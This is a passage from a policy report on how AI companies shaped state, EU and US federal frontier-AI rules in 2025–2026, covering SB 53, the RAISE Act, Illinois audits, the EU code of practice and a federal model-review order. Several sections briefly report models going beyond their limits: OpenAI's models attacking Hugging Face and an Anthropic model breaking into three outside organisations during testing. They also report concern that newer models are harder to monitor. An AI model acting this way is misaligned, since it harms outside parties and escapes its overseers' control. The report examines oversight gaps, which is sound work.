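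Within a year, a serious gap appeared in California's reporting rules. They did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, which OpenAI disclosed by choice. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The late amendments had limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which may have contributed to the gap.

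OpenAI then asked California to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development. OpenAI had just taken similar measures itself, at what it called "great cost". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the rules eventually applied to them, but that the safeguards might still be necessary. The legislative session was nearly over, and Politico said it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

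### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in mid-2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. As Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explained, a company could not release a model if its own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban depended on developers testing honestly, because federal testers and outside auditors had no part in the decision, but it would have given a bad test result legal consequences.

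In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing the RAISE Act's entire text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The two sides settled on the California text with a few changes to strengthen it, City & State New York (2025) reported. Hochul signed the original bill that month and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

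The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced its ban on risky releases with California text that contains no such ban. They also reduced the fines, according to AI Law Wiki, and defined large developers by their revenue instead of their computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact.

Accounts conflict on whether New York also gave up an audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature passed one but lost it in negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The Springfield Business Journal describes only a one-time audit when a developer first became large enough to fall under the law. Several law firms call Illinois the first state to require outside audits, so New York's final law probably does not require annual audits.

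Hochul's draft is the documented source of the rewrite, but who persuaded her is less clear. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and named the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A group aligned with the firm sent New Yorkers mass texts opposing the bill. The American Prospect reported that observers saw the changes as a major victory for AI interests.

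Industry pressure very likely weakened the RAISE Act, but it may not fully explain the final text. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports, citing anonymous sources, that the state's technology lobby, Tech:NYC, preferred some of the act's wording to California's, and that Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. A governor who wanted to match a law already in force in California, and spare companies two sets of rules, could have reached much the same text with less industry pressure.

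### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois went beyond both states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, closely follows their definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But it also requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

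The outside auditor compares a company's conduct with its own framework. If the company promised to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons and skipped one, the audit should reveal it. But the company could still pass if the promised test was too easy, because it decides what its framework promises.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026 (the law firm Latham & Watkins gives July 7). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement on January 1, 2028, so no developer has yet had to undergo an audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

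The technology industry was divided over the bill. TechNet, a trade group, complained that without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Illinois House passed it unanimously. Later amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of an audit and the protection of confidential information. The Daily Herald reported that these addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and an advocacy group called Secure AI. The newspaper also reported a delay from 2027 to 2028 but did not say who had wanted it.

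In July, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said publicly that he supported audits because he wanted democratic governments, not only the labs, to make the critical decisions about frontier safety. He listed independent audits among the elements every state should adopt. OpenAI also had less to fear from this law than from SB 1047. An audit against a company's own framework cannot block a release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already proposed regular outside checks in their June plans for Congress.

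### "Reverse federalism" and the California auditor bills

OpenAI presents these laws as steps in the reverse federalism it described in its blueprint, in which Congress eventually adopts what the states' laws have in common. According to Lehane, California established the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added verification. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), agrees that the three states have created "essentially a national framework".

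Matching laws are cheaper to follow, and they give Congress a tested model to copy, but it is difficult to decide which version the other states should match. New York matched California by giving up stricter provisions, while Illinois kept the shared text and added to it. In July, Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond the core elements, which would have made the existing laws roughly the limit on what states could require. By September, Lehane wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and OpenAI was supporting independent audits in a Massachusetts bill as well. Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, was unimpressed by the label and wrote, "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me."

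On September 9, 2026, OpenAI endorsed two California bills on independent AI assessors. SB 813 creates a process for recognising "independent verification organizations", with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Both bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement came too late to shape either text. Newsom signed both that day, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

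Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 fills the gap left when SB 53 lost its audit requirement. The SB 813 scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. Illinois does require frontier developers to use auditors but, if TechNet is right, has too few standards for them. California now has such standards, so Illinois developers could partly answer TechNet's complaint by using auditors on California's register in 2028.

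### Did existing practice limit the laws or make them possible?

One interpretation of these events is that industry limited state law to what the leading companies were already doing. The late cuts to SB 53, the rewriting of the RAISE Act, and the Chamber's use of the White House commitments to argue against SB 1047 support this view. The other interpretation is that legislators took voluntary practice as a model they could defend as workable, then built on it. Anthropic's 2024 letters support this view, because the company cited its own experience to argue that safety protocols were affordable.

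The second interpretation explains more. SB 1047 was also based on company frameworks, yet it included compulsory audits and a ban on dangerous releases, so copying existing practice did not in itself keep the bill weak. A veto and later bargaining removed those provisions. The laws that followed still went beyond existing practice. No company had been liable to state fines for ignoring its own framework, and annual outside audits were not an industry norm. Even the duties that matched what Anthropic or OpenAI already did were new for any large developer that had published nothing.

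The idea of a cap fits one feature much better, the power to stop a release. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both restricted dangerous releases, industry groups fought both bills, and none of the three laws now in force contains such a restriction. The three laws also don't require developers to submit models to government specialists, so they are weaker than the voluntary CAISI agreements in that respect. But lobbying cannot explain the lack of government testing, because SB 1047 relied on developers' own tests and private auditors too.

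The legislators still want voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Wiener and the lead sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws called on frontier developers to negotiate an agreement to pace the development of more powerful models, with third parties verifying it, according to Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. They stressed that the agreement would not replace legislation, but they wanted the companies to act immediately while governments caught up.

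## How did voluntary commitments feed into the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI with a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with it. Companies that don't sign the code must still follow the Act. The code's chapter on severe risks, published in July 2025, closely resembles what AI companies had promised at the Seoul summit 14 months earlier.

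### What the Act requires

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold and the figure Anthropic later proposed to Congress.

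Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and attack.

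The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk is too much. The code fills in that detail. According to the European Commission's page about the code, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with duties under Article 55. The experts who led the drafting of that chapter called the code a "voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

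A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. Signing makes it simpler to prove compliance. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty. Signatories keep all their duties under the Act, so this reward is smaller than the relief from state rules that OpenAI sought from the White House in 2025.

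### What the companies promised at Seoul

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on May 21, 2024, each company would assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release. It would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy that model. The company would publish all this in a safety framework.

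The promise on outside testing was much looser. Companies would consider the results of evaluations by independent testers or governments "as appropriate", and tell the public whether and how outsiders helped assess the risks. A company could therefore keep the promise by reporting that none had.

The Seoul commitments came too late to influence the duties in the Act. EU negotiators had settled those in December 2023, and the member states gave the law final approval on the day Britain published the Seoul text. But the code of practice had not yet been written. Tech Monitor noted that Yoshua Bengio's report on AI safety came out ahead of the Seoul summit. Bengio later chaired one of the three working groups behind the code's safety chapter, according to its title page (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

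The table compares the two texts.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Code's safety chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Safety framework | Published | Sent to the AI Office; the public gets a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Outside testing | Considered "as appropriate" | Required, with two exemptions |
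| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
| If the company does not comply | Bad publicity | The AI Office can investigate and fine it for breaching the Act |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, and both documents drew on that company practice, so the similarities do not come from Seoul alone. Under the code, officials can check that practice, because the AI Office receives a company's framework and a report on each model, and can ask why the company considers a risk acceptable.

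The code requires companies to publish less than the Seoul promise did. Mistral, the French developer, promised at Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so by the summer of 2026. It has also signed the code, so it must give the AI Office a framework if it builds a model with systemic risk, but the public might see only a summary.

Companies also kept the right to choose their own thresholds. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (November 2026), Martino Lena complained that the office still enforces the rules using definitions it has little power over. A developer decides what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and does not have to disclose that it made these choices. Lena proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help outsiders compare companies, but a company could still choose a lenient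 threshold.

### When outsiders must test a model

The drafters published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final code of July 10, 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Outside testing was contentious because the Act does not require it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, lets developers use either internal or independent external testing.

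The March draft went further by requiring companies to obtain an independent external assessment before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe. The final code kept this requirement, with two exemptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company does not need an external evaluator if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the code is already established, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

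The "similarly safe" exemption spares a company from paying for a full outside examination of every minor update. It depends partly on the two models having comparable scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Benchmarks can miss a new behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and an outside evaluator might be the most likely to notice it. How well the exemption works therefore depends heavily on how sceptically the AI Office examines claims of similarity.

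The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator is harder to judge. Few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, so a shortage of testers could keep a model off the market if there were no exemption. But the exemption also gives companies less reason to help increase the supply of evaluators. The final text limits the danger by expecting companies to search early and to take the missing evaluation into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

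The company appoints the evaluator, which must be qualified and independent but need not be a public body. Here the code resembles Anthropic's later plan for Congress more than the CAISI agreements, under which government specialists examine the model. The code is still stricter than the three American state laws, none of which requires outside testing.

### What industry and its critics asked for

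In a confidential lobby paper in early 2025, Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Euronews (2025) reported.

If either aimed to remove compulsory outside testing, it failed, because the final text kept the requirement. The exemptions made it less burdensome for companies, but a drafter might also have exempted similar models simply to avoid pointless repetition. Companies may have asked for the exemptions, but no documented request matches the wording closely enough to confirm it, unlike with California's SB 1047.

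The clearest match between a submission and the final code comes from HackerOne, a security company that runs schemes paying outsiders for finding faults in software. It had recommended red-teaming, procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities, and such reward schemes. Booth and Woolslayer, writing for the company in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, said that many of its recommendations were "reflected in the final text". This is HackerOne's own account of its success, and it has a commercial interest in rules that create demand for its services. Others may well have made the same suggestions. But the example illustrates that companies wanted different things from the code, and that some gain when the rules become stricter.

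A separate dispute was about which risks companies had to examine. In March 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the third draft put discrimination and harm to privacy on an optional list, although the Act mentions them (CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025)). The same month, members of the European Parliament expressed "grave concern" to the Commission. They accused the drafters of reinterpreting and narrowing a law that legislators had already agreed, and considered the text too favourable to large technology companies, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

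The change reduced what developers would have to assess, but it is less certain that companies caused it. CDT traced it to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from a model's especially advanced capabilities. On that reading, a weapon made with a frontier model's help counts as a systemic risk more easily than biased hiring advice, which a much weaker model could also give. Companies had an obvious reason to favour this reading, but a lawyer could reach it without their help. The Seoul commitments, which also focused on severe risks from the most capable models, may have influenced the drafters too.

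### Who had access to the drafters

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process using interviews and lobby papers. They concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews reported. They named companies including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

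In June, the same campaigners prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). At the end of the month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access just as the process was ending. Requests made in the last weeks are much harder for other participants to see and answer.

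Some participants from outside industry praised the openness of the process but said the pace of drafting and the technical knowledge required were barriers, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). These barriers favour large companies even if officials treat everyone alike, because a company with a policy team in Brussels can respond to a long technical draft in a few weeks and a small charity often can't.

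The Commission presented the companies' involvement as a strength. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. There is a reasonable case for involving the companies, because the code only works if they sign it and they know more than officials about how to test their models. But her statement does not resolve the complaint about unequal access, because "stakeholders" could mean all 1,000 participants or the handful whose signatures the Commission most wanted.

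There is fairly strong evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that this changed particular clauses. The campaigners already held strong views on corporate lobbying, but they relied on documents and interviews, and Nemitz and Oueslati made a similar complaint about the final weeks.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

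Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He was right that the code asks for more than the Act on outside testing. However, Meta still has duties under Article 55 if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. It has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, and it cannot rely on the code to do so.

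xAI supported the safety chapter but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. This was an unusual place for xAI to draw the line, given its poor record on safety frameworks. It must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

Whether a company signed the safety chapter is a poor guide to what it does. Meta had outside firms test Muse Spark without having signed, while the *AI Safety Index* named no outside tester for Grok 4.1 from xAI, which had signed. xAI may have claimed an exemption or used testers it did not name. The Commission could not yet fine companies when Grok 4.1 came out, so for its first year the safety chapter relied on their goodwill almost as much as the Seoul commitments had.

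### What the EU delayed in 2026

Much of European industry said the Act and the code go too far, according to Chatham House. In early July 2025, the chief executives of leading European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause.

They got part of this for other areas of the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It postpones the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027, and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The original date for the first group was August 2026. The proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, so lobbying was not the only reason for it. The Omnibus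 also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown.

None of this postponed the duties on frontier developers, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule a year later. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) noted that models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. That extra time was part of the original timetable.

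### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). It can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, according to Gao (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai). None of the three American state laws gives officials that power. The Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so the office is likely to use this power only after a model is on sale.

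Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told the news site Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Under the Seoul commitments, a company could answer such questions as vaguely as it liked, but it can now be fined if it ignores a repeated request.

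In the summer, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

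By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In these cases the office had apparently not yet used its power to evaluate a model itself. An open letter from three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the office to use this power, because the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

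Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU will have much the same gap as California. Exempting research makes sense when the risk stays inside the laboratory, but these models reached other organisations' computers.

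Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare.

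The EU's legal powers have not given it earlier access to new models than Britain gets through voluntary agreements. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). UK AISI had published findings on an earlier Mythos model within a week of that model's announcement. The comparison is not exact, because ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on models. The AI Office could demand access to a model to run its own evaluation, but it would still need enough specialists to do so.

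## How did industry shape the US government's 2026 review of new models?

In 2026 the US government also set up a way to see new models early, but without a statute like the EU's. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing federal agencies to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. A May draft of the order leaked, so readers can compare it with the signed version. The framework that agencies later wrote is still secret, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' anonymous sources.

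### The cancelled signing

Officials began work on the order after Anthropic announced Mythos. Around the end of April, the White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On May 19, it shared a draft with private-sector representatives, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Trump planned to sign the order two days later.

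The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump explained that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

Unnamed sources told Semafor that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks helped persuade the White House to drop the executive order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but not what Musk and Zuckerberg told him. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised the president. He argued that AI companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could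 slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which cites Politico.

The companies took different positions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary review. xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI only two weeks earlier, so if Musk did oppose the order, he did not oppose all government testing.

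One of Axios's sources, however, said the main reason for the cancellation was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some reports blamed the absence of several chief executives, who could not attend and planned to send deputies. The calls probably mattered, since the cancellation came within hours of them, but Trump may not have needed much persuading.

Companies also helped to revive the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that it could not postpone an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles worked on a new version with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Among Trump's supporters, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.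 Trump approved the revised order on the night of June 1, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone.

### From 90 days to 30

The signed order is nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable differences. The draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30 days. The signed order also requires agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary as well as the director of NIST, while the draft named only the director. No published account links the second change to a company's request, and a department head wanting a formal role would explain it.

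Some industry officials had wanted a window of 14 days, according to BGR. The administration cut the window from the draft's 90 days to 30, which Fortune (2026) reported was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

The shorter window shows industry influence more clearly than any other change to the order. WIRED's sources said that AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome, and that Trump approved 30 because he felt enough of the industry would accept it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks with the reduction. The change came within two weeks of the reported warnings, and the account from WIRED's sources links the two.

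The evidence is still weaker than for California's SB 1047, where Anthropic's letter to legislators is public. The 2026 drafts are written evidence, but the requests are known only secondhand, and BGR does not name the companies that wanted 14 days. Sacks is also hard to classify, because he is both a technology investor and a presidential adviser.

The change made the review less demanding, because testers with a month have less time to find a flaw and the developer has less time to fix it. The effect was probably smaller than it looks, since both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme and a developer could have offered a single week under either text. A shorter window may also attract more participants. Frazier and Rozenshtein pointed out that a company that accepted a 90-day review would release its model later than a rival that refused.

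They also doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model submitted. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had noted that companies released six models in a recent three-month period. At that rate, if every developer used the full window, the government would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day limit and about two with a 30-day limit.

### What Sacks did not change

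Axios's sources credited Sacks with securing the shorter window, a voluntary framework (some officials wanted a mandatory one), and a promise that the order would apply only to advanced models. He and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also reportedly pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing.

All three features were already in the May draft, which Gizmodo published in full, so they were not concessions made after the signing was cancelled. Sacks may have won them before the draft leaked, or defended them in the final talks.

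The draft order called the framework voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing as the final order, word for word. Some accounts describe the draft as mandatory, which makes industry's success look much larger than it was. TNW's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contrasted the final order with the draft's "90-day mandatory testing", and TNW repeated the claim in September. WIRED also wrote that the earlier proposal would have required companies to provide access. Lennett (2026) compared the two texts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* and described both correctly.

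Observers also disagreed about who had won. Politico called the shorter window "the AI industry's latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document anyway. Cooksey's view fits the drafts better, because the government still got a settled role even though companies that wanted a lighter review got one.

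At least one industry complaint had no effect. In May, a technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead work on AI models' security flaws, which other agencies usually handle, but the Treasury kept that role in the signed order. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggests that the administration wanted to protect the financial sector and that Treasury Secretary Bessent had already taken the lead in talking to developers.

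### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, sets up the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to do two things.

They had to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance whether its model will qualify. Because the threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

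The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access.

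Under the order, the window runs until the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. These partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers got it. The order does not set how long partners have the model before the public release, so the government might see a model well over a month before the public does.

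The joint choice of early-access partners may matter more to companies than the length of the window. Early access is valuable to customers, and Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that officials could use their say in who gets it to favour some firms over others. They considered that risk acceptable given the threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The last clause of Section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Companies had wanted this assurance, but it may add little. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a supporting statute, and the order cites none. The clause also does not restrict powers that officials hold under other laws, as Anthropic found later that month when the government forced it to withdraw its best models.

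Section 3 also has no provision for a bad test result. The developer has no duty to fix a problem, delay the release or publish the findings. Like the CAISI agreements, the order sets out clearly who does the testing but little else.

### The August framework

The order required officials to design the framework with developers. By early July, officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI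 framework, official says*).

The next day the White House went through the framework with Nvidia and leading developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says Microsoft also knows the details. The White House said it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. Even so, most competitors apparently did not get the chance those three had to change the text before it was final.

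The fullest description of the contents is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. According to them:

- the framework covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither term clearly;
- companies should submit versions as close to public release as possible;
- during the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access;
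- officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

When officials test a nearly finished model, they learn more about the product customers will get, including its safeguards, but the developer has little time left to change it. Companies may prefer late testing because they don't have to reveal early research, but testers could also want it because results from an early version soon go out of date. No published request shows which side proposed it.

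It is unclear whose employees the limit on access covers. Nolan took it to mean that a company's staff could not freely use a model while the government examined it. That would be a substantial new restriction, because companies often use a model widely before outside testers have finished. But the order also calls for protection against insider risks when the government has access to a model, so the limit might instead apply to government employees and mainly protect the company's property.

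It is also unclear whether a developer can show a model to an allied government during the review. An industry source raised this problem with Axios in May, when the review window was still 90 days. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the arrangement de facto licensing, still listed the question as unresolved in October. The answer matters to UK AISI because it relies on companies for early access.

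### Who wanted open-weight models left out?

The executive order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework reportedly excludes open models and says nothing in it should restrict them after release. The scope therefore seems to have narrowed between June and August, which would benefit companies that publish their models' weights.

Nvidia is the obvious company to suspect of influencing the review. It is a leading American developer of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the last week of July, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). The agencies were finishing the framework that week. Nvidia staff then took part in the August 4 meetings, which covered open models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

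This is evidence of access and good timing, but not of a request, since none of these reports describes what Huang asked for. Outsiders have not seen an earlier draft of the framework, so they cannot tell whether officials ever planned to include open models. The administration also had a plausible reason of its own to leave them out. An American review would not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it could have slowed American open models without slowing their Chinese competitors.

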